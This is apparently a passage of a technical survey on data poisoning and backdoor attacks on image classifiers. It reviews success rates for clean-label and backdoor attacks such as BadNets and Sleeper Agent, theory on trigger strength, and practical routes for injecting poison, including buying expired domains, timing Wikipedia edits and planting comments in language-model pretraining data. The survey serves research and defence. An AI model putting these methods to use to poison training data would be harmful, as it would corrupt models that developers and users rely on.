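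All the poison images come from one class, so an attacker would need access to a substantial share of that class's images. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so poisoning 0.05% of the training set means poisoning about half a class. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training set means poisoning 500 of the 5,000 images in the class.

Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains classifiers without revealing how. They used larger changes, of up to 32 steps, and tested a single target. In one of five runs, the classifier gave the target the attacker's label.

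### The same attacks under common conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that the success rates of these attacks depended heavily on test conditions, which differed for each attack. When they recreated the original conditions for feature collision, it succeeded in 92% of 100 attempts. The success rate fell to 51% when they used common training practices, including random crops and mirroring, and to 7% when they kept the original training but mirrored the target image.

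Some of the original experiments also used only one or two pairs of classes, such as frogs and planes. Others allowed changes so strong that the poison was no longer clean-label in any useful sense. In one recreated example, feature collision made an image of a cat unrecognisable.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a common benchmark with random targets and changes of at most 8 steps. The attacker could alter 25 of 2,500 images when only the last layer was trained, 500 of 50,000 when the model was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and 250 of 100,000 on TinyImageNet. The table gives success rates as percentages.

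| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Convex polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44.0 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26.0 | 32.0 |

On TinyImageNet, the bullseye polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts and gradient matching in 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The other columns are each based on at least 100 attempts. The CIFAR-10 figures for training from scratch are averages over three network designs, only one of which the attacker knew. In Geiping and colleagues' own run of this test, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time against the known design, ResNet-18, and 8% of the time against the very different VGG11. When they made the poison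 with six networks covering all three designs, success against VGG11 rose to 35%.

### How much the attacker must know

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) restricted an attacker in four ways, whose initials spell FAIL. The attacker may not know all the *features* the classifier uses, its learning *algorithm* or the training *instances*, and may have limited *leverage*, meaning that the attacker cannot change some features. In this paper, a feature is any input to the classifier, such as a pixel. Their attack, StingRay, resembles feature collision but uses several poison images.

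Against a CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded on 70 of 100 targets when the attacker knew everything. When the attacker was restricted, the success rate ranged from 62% to 78%. It was 63% or 71% when the attacker saw only the central part of each image, depending on the size of that part, and 65% when the attacker's stand-in network had one layer fewer than the victim's. With 100 targets, chance alone can shift a rate of 70% by about 9 points, so none of these restrictions had a clear effect.

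Keeping features secret worked much better as a defense for a program that detects malicious Android apps from 545,333 features. The StingRay attack succeeded half the time when the attacker knew all the features, 12% of the time when the attacker knew 60% of them, and 3% of the time when the attacker knew 20%. A developer can keep some facts about an app secret, such as its reputation score, but anyone can see the pixels of a public photograph.

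Suciu and colleagues' image results look more alarming than the benchmark, where the bullseye polytope attack's success rate fell from 85% to 8.5% when the attacker didn't know the victim's network. The benchmark used entirely different network designs, whereas Suciu and colleagues' substitute networks closely resembled the victim's. Their attacker also had unusual control over training. The victim's network had already learned from clean images and was then trained on further small batches, in which at least an eighth of the images were poisoned.

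### Why some targets are much easier than others

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes, using each of the nine other classes as the poison class. They made eight attempts at each of the 900 combinations of image and poison class, training a new ResNet-18 every time. The poisoning budget was 1%, and the attacker knew the clean training images, the network's design and the training procedure.

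The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack succeeded in all eight attempts for 58.67% of the combinations, but in at most three for 17.44%.

Xu and colleagues suspected that an image is hard to attack if networks classify it correctly early in training and keep doing so. They measured this with ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA):

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{C}{RK}.$$

Here $R$ is the number of separate training runs on clean data and $K$ is the number of passes through the training set in each run. After every pass, the network labels the target, and $C$ counts how often it gives the true label. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 runs of 40 passes each, so EPA is the share of 4,000 predictions that were correct. Computing EPA doesn't require running an attack.

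One picture of a car was classified correctly in 3,995 of 4,000 predictions, and 22% of attacks on it succeeded. Another was classified correctly in 2,710 of 4,000, and 90% of attacks on it succeeded. This is plausibly because many clean training images resemble the first car and support its label, while fewer do so for the second. The hard cases behind the theoretical bound of order $d\eta$ are likewise pictures with few clean copies.

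Xu and colleagues then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in every class. They again used all nine poison classes, with eight attempts per poison class, for a total of 72,000 attempts. For planes, the success rate was 47.28% for the high-EPA images and 93.83% for the low-EPA images. Cats and dogs were easy targets in general, and networks also classify them less accurately without any poison.

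Some of these successes are not due to poison. Clean networks usually misclassify images with very low EPA, and in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and poison class, a clean network already gave the attacker's label. Xu and colleagues say they removed these cases from a later analysis but not from this comparison. Including them probably has little effect on the contrast. Even if a quarter of the low-EPA combinations for planes were such cases and all counted as successes, the rest would still have succeeded about 92% of the time.

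Another experiment by Xu and colleagues largely avoids this problem. They froze a network trained on CIFAR-100, trained only a new last layer, and kept only targets that every clean run classified correctly at the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of high-EPA targets and 28.4% of low-EPA targets. The bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%, respectively.

The network's confidence at the end of training is a poor substitute for EPA. In one test with planes as targets and "bird" as the poison class, the network had an average confidence of 99.85% in the right label for high-EPA images, and 46.8% of attacks succeeded. Xu and colleagues also picked images with lower EPA but very high confidence after training. The average confidence for these was 99.99%, yet 90.5% of attacks succeeded.

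EPA predicts attack success much less well for ordinary images than for those at the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, barely distinguishable from chance. For the bullseye polytope it was −0.511. The correlation for gradient matching may be weak partly because, at a 1% budget, the attack nearly always succeeds on many images, which leaves little variation to predict.

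The difference between steady and unsteady images is easier to see at smaller budgets. Xu and colleagues tested this on pictures of dogs because nearly all attacks on those pictures succeed at a budget of 1%.

| Poison budget | Poison images | Success, high-EPA dogs (%) | Success, low-EPA dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| 0.75% | 375 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
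| 0.25% | 125 | 58.8 | 95.0 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26.3 | 66.2 |

Adding more poison only partly makes up for a hard target. In another test, with ten images in each group, attacks on high-EPA images succeeded 63.8% of the time at a poison budget of 1%, 77.5% at 2%, and 72.5% at 5%. Attacks on low-EPA images reached 70% at a budget of 0.1%, or 50 poison images, while reaching 70% on high-EPA images took 750.

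EPA failed to predict which images were easiest to attack on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. The least steady images, those with low EPA, were the hardest to attack, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. With a budget of 0.05%, or 50 images, gradient matching towards one poison class succeeded in 65.6% of attempts on high-EPA images, 84.4% on medium-EPA images and 25% on low-EPA images. For a second poison class, the rates were 78.1%, 93.8% and 53.1%.

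Xu and colleagues blame underfitting. With so few images per class, the networks learn the classes poorly, and their predictions during training are erratic. The number of classes may also matter, since an image with unstable predictions can move towards any of 199 wrong labels, not necessarily the one the attacker wants. The test was also small. Xu and colleagues computed EPA from eight training runs instead of 100, and the published percentages are consistent with only four images per group.

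EPA takes no account of the poison class, which also affects success. For ships, the average success rate ranged from 67% for the hardest poison class to 93% for the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore defined a poisoning distance,

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f_{\theta - \eta g}(t) = y_p\},$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the parameters of a clean network, $y_p$ is the poison class and $g$ is the gradient of the loss for the target with that label. It is the size of the smallest single step along this gradient that makes the network give the false label. In eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the easiest poison class had a smaller average distance than the hardest. The exceptions were cats and horses. Xu and colleagues also adapted Lu and colleagues' threshold for the budget that given parameters require, and it too ranked eight of the ten classes correctly.

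Xu and colleagues recommend testing new attacks on high-EPA images, because success on easy targets is weak evidence of an attack's strength. Easy targets matter more to a developer, since an attacker with several acceptable targets can choose the easiest. Xu and colleagues suggest giving easy targets extra protection, for example by having people inspect them.

New images usually arrive without a true label, so they also propose a version of EPA that counts how often the networks give an image its most common predicted label. This version predicts an attack's success slightly less well. Both versions assume that the developer can train on data known to be clean, which someone worried about poisoning may not have.

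### Attacking a group of similar images

An attacker may care more about a kind of image than about a particular photograph. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines such a group of images with a filter function that returns 1 for images in the group and 0 for all others. The attacker wants to raise the error rate as much as possible on images in the group and as little as possible on the rest. The attack is ordinary targeted poisoning when the group contains a single image and indiscriminate poisoning when it contains every image.

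The attack is simple but not clean-label. The attacker needs a separate collection of similar data but does not need to know anything about the victim's network or training images. They can find groups by using existing annotations, such as age and race in a collection of faces, or by training a network on the separate collection and sorting the images into clusters with similar features. The attacker then adds images from the chosen group to the training set, all with the same wrong label.

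Jagielski and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images equally between the victim and the attacker and sorted them into 100 clusters. They then retrained all layers of a VGG-16 network already trained on ImageNet. When they added as many poison images as the targeted cluster contained, about 180 on average or 0.7% of the training set, the error rate rose by an average of 61.6 percentage points in the five worst-affected clusters. Error on all other images rose by 1.3 points. For a smaller network trained from scratch, the average rise in the five worst-affected clusters was 32.7 points.

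These figures describe the most vulnerable groups, which Jagielski and colleagues identified by measuring the damage afterwards. The average for the ten worst groups on VGG-16 was 51.8 points. An attacker would have to guess in advance which groups are most vulnerable or accept a smaller effect.

The damage extends to images of the group that are new to the attacker, whereas mirroring the target was enough to defeat most feature-collision attacks. However, the poison images carry false labels that a careful person could notice. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that classifiers which decide from nearby training examples are inherently vulnerable to such attacks. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, gives an image the most common label among the training images most similar to it. If the attacker's images outnumber the correctly labelled ones among these, the classifier assigns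 the false label, however much clean data there is elsewhere.

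## Teaching a classifier to obey a hidden trigger

Jagielski and colleagues' attack needs an existing group of similar images, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the group by choosing a trigger pattern that ordinary images lack. Adding the trigger to any image puts it in the group, so the attacker can decide after training which images the classifier will get wrong.

### Why the trigger becomes the easiest evidence

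Suppose an attacker puts a small yellow square on photographs of all kinds and labels every one of them "frog". Among the training images with a yellow square, wheels and ears then predict nothing, because the label is always "frog". Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, work out what an ideal classifier would learn from such data. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image $x$ among clean images and $q(x)$ its probability among triggered ones. The poison rate is $\varphi$, the attacker's chosen class is $t$, and $P_{clean}(t \mid x)$ is the probability that $t$ is the true label. After poisoning, the probability of the label $t$ is

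$$P(t \mid x) = \frac{(1-\varphi)\,p(x)\,P_{clean}(t \mid x) + \varphi\, q(x)}{(1-\varphi)\,p(x) + \varphi\, q(x)}.$$

For a car, $P_{clean}(t \mid x)$ is zero, so the probability that the ideal classifier gives to "frog" depends only on the ratio of $\varphi q(x)$ to $(1-\varphi)p(x)$. At a poison rate of 1%, the two are equal when the image is 99 times as probable among triggered images as among clean ones. A car with a yellow square might be 10,000 times as probable among triggered images, and the classifier then gives "frog" a probability of 99%. If a car without the square is 10,000 times as probable among clean images, the classifier gives "frog" a probability of one in a million. A classifier can therefore have both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, as long as the trigger is rare in ordinary images.

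Image classifiers easily learn a fixed pattern during training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with a shallow two-layer branch beside its main layers and poisoned the training set with five attacks. In the first few passes through the data, the shallow branch gave the attacker's label to triggered images more often than the main layers did, although it was worse at classifying ordinary images. Recognising a dog takes many layers because dogs differ in pose, colour and background, while a few neurons can detect a pattern that all poisoned images share. Zhu and colleagues built a defence on this difference.

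### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays another company to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if its accuracy on clean images is high enough. The attacker can't change the network's design, so the network's ordinary parameters have to detect the trigger as well as classify the images. Gu and colleagues created the backdoors mainly by poisoning the training set, but in some cases they also had to adjust training settings such as the step size, which someone who only supplies images could not do.

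Their first experiments used MNIST and a small convolutional network that classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels, placed in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner was dark in all the original images. They then added the trigger to copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies false labels, and retrained the network with them included.

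In one series of experiments, Gu and colleagues used a single-pixel trigger to make the network label one chosen digit as another, and tried all 90 possible pairs. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not receive the false label. In another experiment, the trigger raised every label by one, so that a triggered 3 was labelled "4". This is harder, because the network must still recognise the digit to give the attacker's answer. The average error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% without a backdoor, and the trigger failed on 0.56% of images.

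Gu and colleagues then examined the networks that raised every digit by one. The first layer of a convolutional network consists of filters, small pattern detectors that scan the whole image, and some filters in these networks appeared to respond only to the trigger. The attack still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable but raised the error on clean digits.

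The traffic-sign experiments used 8,612 photographs of American roads, taken from cars, and a network that both finds signs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues pasted them onto stop signs in the training images and labelled these "speed limit". The results in per cent were:

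| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues stress that average accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell by 4 to 12 points. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect for each class might have become suspicious.

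Another version of the attack gave signs with a yellow square a random wrong label. The resulting network correctly classified 86.4% of clean signs but only 1.3% of signs with the square. A network without a backdoor correctly classified 82.0% of the same signs with the square. The square alone lowered that network's accuracy by 8 percentage points, probably because it covers part of the sign, and the backdoor accounts for the rest of the drop.

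A customer may also retrain a downloaded network for a different task. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American signs, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs in five categories. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the yellow square. A network retrained from a clean original scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on signs with the square. The backdoor survived, though weakened, because the retained layers still contained neurons that responded to the square. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20 before handing over the network, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the square and 68.3% on clean signs. An attacker who can only poison the training data cannot edit the trained network's weights in this way.

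### Triggers under correct labels

Anyone who checks the BadNets training images will see stop signs with the label "speed limit". An attacker who wants every label to look right can put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. An image of a frog with a yellow square, for example, keeps the label "frog".

This means that learning the trigger barely reduces the loss, because the network can already recognise the frog without the square. The training set also contains no cars with yellow squares, so both $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are practically zero for such a car, and Wang and colleagues' formula no longer determines its label. The attack works only if the network relies on the square strongly enough to override the car's wheels and windows.

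*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) describes an attack that alters target-class images before adding the trigger. A person still sees a frog, for example, but the frog is harder for a network to recognise, so the trigger becomes easier to learn as evidence for the label. The attacker alters the images using either adversarial examples or a generative model, which produces images from lists of numbers. With the generative model, the attacker finds the numbers that reproduce the frog and moves them part of the way towards those of an image from another class.

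The attack's success depends heavily on the amount of distortion. *HaS-Nets* (2020) reports a test of the generative version with 25% of the target class poisoned. At a distortion setting of 1.0, the attack succeeded on 61% of triggered images on Fashion-MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. At 0.4, it failed to create a backdoor on either dataset.

Success also depends on the number of poisoned images. When Zhu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the target class, Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded on only 1.78% of triggered images. SIG, another clean-label attack from 2019, overlays a faint wave pattern and succeeded on 48.18%. On CIFAR-10, 10% of a class is 500 images, or 1% of the training set, which would be plenty for an attack with false labels. In their main comparison, Zhu and colleagues poisoned half of the target class for these two attacks. The table gives attack success rates in per cent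 for three CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Labels | WRN-16-1 | ResNet-18 | PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | False | 99.93 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| SIG | Correct | 70.50 | 64.79 | 78.36 |
| Turner and colleagues | Correct | 95.44 | 94.73 | 45.89 |
| Narcissus | Correct | 95.53 | 99.36 | 95.49 |
| PCBA | Correct | 99.51 | 99.90 | 98.11 |

Even with half the class poisoned, the success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack was only half as high on PreActResNet-18 as on ResNet-18, though the two networks differ mainly in the order of operations inside each block. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network therefore can't rely on this attack.

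Narcissus, an attack from 2023, avoids the competition between trigger and content in another way. It computes a trigger that a network treats as strong evidence for the target class, so the trigger and the image's content both support the same label. The high success rates of Narcissus and PCBA are hard to compare with those of the other attacks. Zhu and colleagues used a default poison rate of 10%, but they count clean-label rates sometimes as a share of all training images and sometimes as a share of the target class. On CIFAR-10, 10% could therefore mean the whole target class or a tenth of it.

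Wu and colleagues' PCBA (2025) selects the images to poison and the trigger together. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, good candidates would be images that are already hard for networks to classify, because their content competes least with the trigger. Zhu and colleagues say they picked their poisoned images at random, so their figures may not measure the benefit of careful selection. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 backdoor, which used 20 images chosen for their variety, is better evidence that careful selection can keep the number of poisoned images small.

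In all these clean-label attacks, the trigger appears in the training images, where someone might notice it. Sleeper Agent (Souri et al., 2022) keeps the trigger out of the training set, so it first appears at test time. The attack works on networks trained from scratch and applies the gradient matching of *Witches' Brew* to a set of triggered images instead of a single target. For example, faintly altered frog images produce a gradient similar to that of triggered car images labeled "frog".

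Sleeper Agent teaches a classifier to obey a trigger that does not appear in the training data. This is harder than placing the trigger in the data, and it requires the attacker to train a stand-in network. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Sleeper Agent on MNIST with a poison rate of 0.3% and a faint trigger, and it succeeded on 28.6% of triggered images.

### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

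An attacker can make the trigger in the training images as strong as they like, but has less freedom at test time, when a sticker on a real sign must stay small. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, therefore kept the test trigger fixed and varied the strength of the training trigger. They found that beyond a certain point, strengthening the training trigger weakens the backdoor.

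The model has two equally common classes, $+1$ and $-1$. Each image is a list of numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred at $\mu$ for class $+1$ and $-\mu$ for class $-1$. The attacker takes a share $\varphi$ of the training set, all from class $-1$, adds $\alpha v$ to each image and relabels them $+1$. Here $v$ is a fixed pattern of length 1, and $\alpha$ is the trigger strength. The classifier is linear, with weights $\theta$, and returns the sign of an image's score.

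Two quantities decide the outcome. The trigger alignment $h_v = v^\top\theta$ is the amount that one unit of trigger adds to the score. The content alignment $h_\mu = \mu^\top\theta$ measures how strongly the weights respond to the real difference between the classes. If training minimises the squared error and $v$ has nothing to do with $\mu$, the average trigger alignment is, for large data sets,

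$$h_v(\alpha) = \frac{a\,\alpha}{b + c\,\alpha^2},$$

$$a = \tau\varphi g_v\bigl(1 + 2\tau(1-\varphi)g_\mu\bigr), \qquad b = 1 + \tau g_\mu, \qquad c = \tau\varphi g_v\bigl(1 + \tau(1-\varphi)g_\mu\bigr).$$

The number $g_\mu$ is large if the two classes are far apart compared with their scatter, and $g_v$ is large if images vary little in the direction of the trigger. The factor $\tau$ is close to 1 when there are many more training images than pixels. The fraction grows in proportion to $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small, peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{b/c}$, and shrinks when $\alpha$ is large because the squared term in the denominator dominates.

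A simple case has $\tau = g_\mu = g_v = 1$ and a poison rate of 5%. Then $a = 0.145$, $b = 2$ and $c = 0.0975$, and the peak is at a strength of about 4.5. Suppose the attacker's test trigger always has strength 5. The attack succeeds if this trigger pushes the score of an image from class $-1$ above zero, which happens with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{5h_v - h_\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formulas give:

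| Training strength $\alpha$ | Trigger alignment $h_v$ | Content alignment $h_\mu$ | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.450 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.452 | 41% |
| 4.5 | 0.164 | 0.468 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.481 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.485 | 39% |

The 16% in the top row are ordinary mistakes, since the classes overlap. At a strength of 1, the trigger is hard to distinguish from natural variation. At a strength of 20, a small weight on the trigger is enough to fit the poisoned training images, so training doesn't make it much larger. The test trigger is only a quarter as strong, so this small weight has little effect on the classifier's predictions.

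Classifiers trained with the logistic loss, the negative logarithm used throughout deep learning, show the same peak. As in Lu and colleagues' gradient cancelling, poisoned images that the classifier already labels very confidently hardly influence its weights. Flynn and colleagues proved that, for this loss, the trigger alignment shrinks towards zero at least as fast as $\ln(\alpha)/\alpha$.

The content alignment, by contrast, keeps rising with $\alpha$. When the trigger is weak, the poisoned images are little more than mislabelled members of class $-1$, and they pull the classifier away from the correct rule. As the trigger gets stronger, the classifier can use it to fit the poisoned images and learn the correct rule from the clean ones.

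Whether a higher content alignment improves clean accuracy depends on the amount of data. If the training images far outnumber the pixels, it mostly scales up all the scores, which changes no labels. With less data, the weights also contain random noise from the particular training sample, and a stronger response to the real content reduces the relative effect of that noise on the score. For planes and cars in CIFAR-10, with about three training images per colour value, Flynn and colleagues calculated that this noise makes up about 20% of the variance of the score, so clean accuracy should rise with $\alpha$.

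The trigger's direction matters as much as its strength. The attacker does best with the pattern along which images naturally vary least, because little in the clean data then interferes with it. In the example above, reducing the variance in the trigger's direction to a quarter of its original value raises $g_v$ from 1 to 4. The peak alignment rises from 0.16 to 0.33, and the attacker reaches it with half the trigger strength. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, so patterns that change from one pixel to the next are probably among these low-variance directions.

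More poison doesn't always strengthen the backdoor. At a training strength of 1, raising the poison rate from 5% to 40% lifts the trigger alignment in the example from 0.069 to 0.333. At a strength of 20, the same increase lowers it slightly, from 0.071 to 0.068, because a small weight already fits the poisoned images and more copies add nothing. In both cases, the larger share of false labels lowers the content alignment.

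Flynn and colleagues checked the theory on CIFAR-10 planes and cars, with a poison rate of 5% and a test trigger of strength 0.5. They trained logistic regression 25 times each on the real photographs and on artificial Gaussian data with the same averages and covariances. In both cases, as the training trigger got stronger, clean accuracy rose, while attack success peaked and then fell. Both measures stayed close to the theoretical curves.

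The theory does not cover deep networks, but a ResNet-18 behaved the same way. In averages over 25 runs with a 2-by-2-pixel trigger in one corner, its clean accuracy rose with $\alpha$, while attack success rose and then fell. Flynn and colleagues then tested 20 trigger patterns with different natural variances, all at strength 0.5, and the low-variance ones worked best. These tests involved only two classes, so they don't show where attack success peaks for classifiers with more classes.

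### Small classes and a large target class

Most of the experiments described so far used training sets with classes of about equal size, but real datasets are often imbalanced. Lin and colleagues point out that healthy cases can outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to 1 in medical data. They tested whether such an imbalance helps an attacker who wants the classifier to assign images from a small class to the largest one.

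They kept the zeros in MNIST as one large class and cut the other nine digit classes down to the same smaller size. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. They poisoned images from the nine small classes, labelled them "0", and trained a small convolutional network. The table shows success rates in per cent for five of the nine attacks, all with a poison rate of 0.3%. The triggers were faint, with a length below 0.8. On the usual scale, where black is 0 and white is 1, a trigger that turns one black pixel white has length 1.

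| Attack | Balanced | Ratio 10 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 |
| Blend (overlays a second picture) | 16.3 | 18.8 | 22.9 |
| SIG | 29.0 | 33.7 | 38.2 |
| WaNet (warps the image slightly) | 35.8 | 46.0 | 55.1 |
| Sleeper Agent | 28.6 | 36.9 | 48.6 |

The success rates of all nine attacks rose by 6 to 23 percentage points between the balanced set and the set with an imbalance ratio of 200. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the majority class. A network trained mostly on zeros already tends to predict "0" when its confidence is low, so the trigger only has to strengthen that tendency.

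Part of the increase may come from the scarcity of clean examples that contradict the poison, rather than from the size of the target class. At a ratio of 200, each of the nine small classes has about 30 images, and the whole training set has little more than 6,000. A poison rate of 0.3% means about 18 images, or nearly 7% of all the images in the small classes. In the balanced set, the same rate means about 180 images, but these are only 0.3% of the images in the same nine classes.

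Lin and colleagues also compared training sets with the same number of poisoned images, and the imbalanced sets were again more vulnerable. With 18 poisoned images in each, however, the poison rate is ten times as high in the small set as in the full one. The distinction matters little to a developer, because rare classes in real collections have both problems. An attacker who wants a cancer classified as healthy benefits from both the few cancer images and the many healthy ones.

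### Stickers on real objects

The drawn triggers in these experiments are identical in every test image, except for those that adapt to the picture, but a physical trigger changes with light, distance and viewing angle. Gu and colleagues tested a physical trigger by photographing a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it. In the training images, they had scaled the network's yellow-square trigger to the size of each sign but could not match the sign's angle. The network still labelled the photographed stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

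A single photograph shows that a trigger drawn on a computer can carry over to a real object, but not how often it does so from a moving car or at night. Flynn and colleagues' model gives a rough estimate of the effect of poor light. If the attacker trains at the best strength of 4.5 in the example above, and poor light halves the strength of the test trigger from 5 to 2.5, attack success falls from 76% to 45%. An attacker can partly compensate by varying the trigger in the training images.

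### Vision transformers

Nearly all the networks in this section are convolutional. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and computes at every layer how much each patch should draw on the others. Zhu and colleagues tested three sizes of vision transformer on ImageNet, starting with clean pretrained networks and training them further on data with BadNets triggers and false labels. The table gives results in per cent.

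| Network | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | Attack success, 1% poison | Clean accuracy, 10% poison | Attack success, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T (smallest) | 71.21 | 0.19 | 71.08 | 97.89 |
| ViT-S | 79.10 | 0.15 | 78.99 | 98.12 |
| ViT-B (largest) | 81.90 | 97.02 | 81.55 | 97.27 |

Poisoning one per cent of ImageNet, about 12,800 images, left no usable backdoor in the two smaller networks, but the largest learned the trigger almost completely. All three networks have 12 layers, but the largest represents each patch with 768 numbers, compared with 384 and 192 in the others. Greater capacity may make it easier to add a rule for the trigger without disturbing what the network has already learned, though three networks are too few to confirm this.

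The failures at 1% are surprising, given that 20 images were enough on CIFAR-10. Pretraining probably matters, because a pretrained network has already learned to classify from the real content and needs only small adjustments, while a network trained from scratch learns the trigger and the content together. A poison rate that fails in one setting may therefore succeed in another. Clean accuracy does not show whether the attack has worked. It differed by at most 0.35 percentage points between the two poison rates, although attack success in the smaller networks rose from almost zero to about 98%.

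## How manipulated images enter training sets

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers edited the training set themselves, but an outside attacker first has to get manipulated images or labels into it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) observes that hundreds of papers assume such access, while few examine how an attacker would gain it. The ways in depend on where a developer gets the images, the labels and any ready-made parts of the classifier.

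| Stage | Who could interfere | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Images on the open web | Website owners, people who upload images | Images, often with their captions |
| Published list of web addresses | Whoever owns an address when someone downloads the images | Images, but not captions |
| Labelling | Paid labellers, suppliers of labelling software | Labels, but not images |
| Pretrained network | Whoever trained or uploaded it | The parameters a developer starts from |
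| Image generator | Whoever trained or uploaded it | The images it generates |

### Images on the open web

Large image collections usually start with a scraper, a program that visits web pages and saves images with nearby text. Anyone who runs a website or posts on one can put images where a scraper may collect them. If people later check the labels, as they did for ImageNet, the uploader needs clean-label poison, which is manipulated images whose labels look correct. In collections of hundreds of millions of images, the label is normally a caption from the same web page. Nobody checks these captions by hand, so an uploader may control both the image and its label.

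The image still has to pass automatic filters. The makers of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, used a trained network to discard pairs whose caption did not fit the image. Studies of poisoning rarely count such losses. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did so for text. They estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would reach the training data of a language model. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comment sections. The researchers inserted comments into stored copies of such pages. Of these comments, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality. The chance of success on a random page is therefore

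$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about one in 750. Advertisements failed completely, because their content does not appear in the text that the crawler saves. These rates do not carry over to images, which go through different filters, but they show how much poison can disappear between a web page and a model.

Earlier training can also protect a model. *Nightshade* (2023) poisoned text-to-image generators by pairing images with mismatched text. Pretrained generators, which had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean examples, were harder to poison than a generator trained from scratch on a million image-text pairs.

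Moderators remove many bad uploads, but a collector may copy them first. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its English edition twice a month and goes through the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could estimate when it would copy an article, usually to within half an hour. They calculated that a malicious edit made just beforehand would end up in the published copy for 6.5% of articles, even if editors soon undid it. Such edits mainly threaten text datasets, although some image lists include images from Wikipedia. The researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back while moderators review it, since editors undo about 50% of the vandalism they eventually catch within five minutes and 90% within a day.

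### Lists of web addresses

The largest collections are lists of web addresses with captions. LAION-5B has five billion of them. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy rules can also prevent the makers of such lists from distributing copies of the images. Users download the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the makers compiled and filtered the list. If a website's domain name has expired in the meantime, anyone can buy the name and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The new owner can't change the caption, but the new image hasn't gone through the makers' filters.

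In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in ten lists had expired. They calculated what share of each list's images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the expired domains with the most images per dollar. The table shows six of the lists, and its last column multiplies the share by the size of the list.

| List | Released | On expired domains (%) | Buyable for $1,000 (%) | Images for $1,000 |
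|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48 | 0.32 | 190 |
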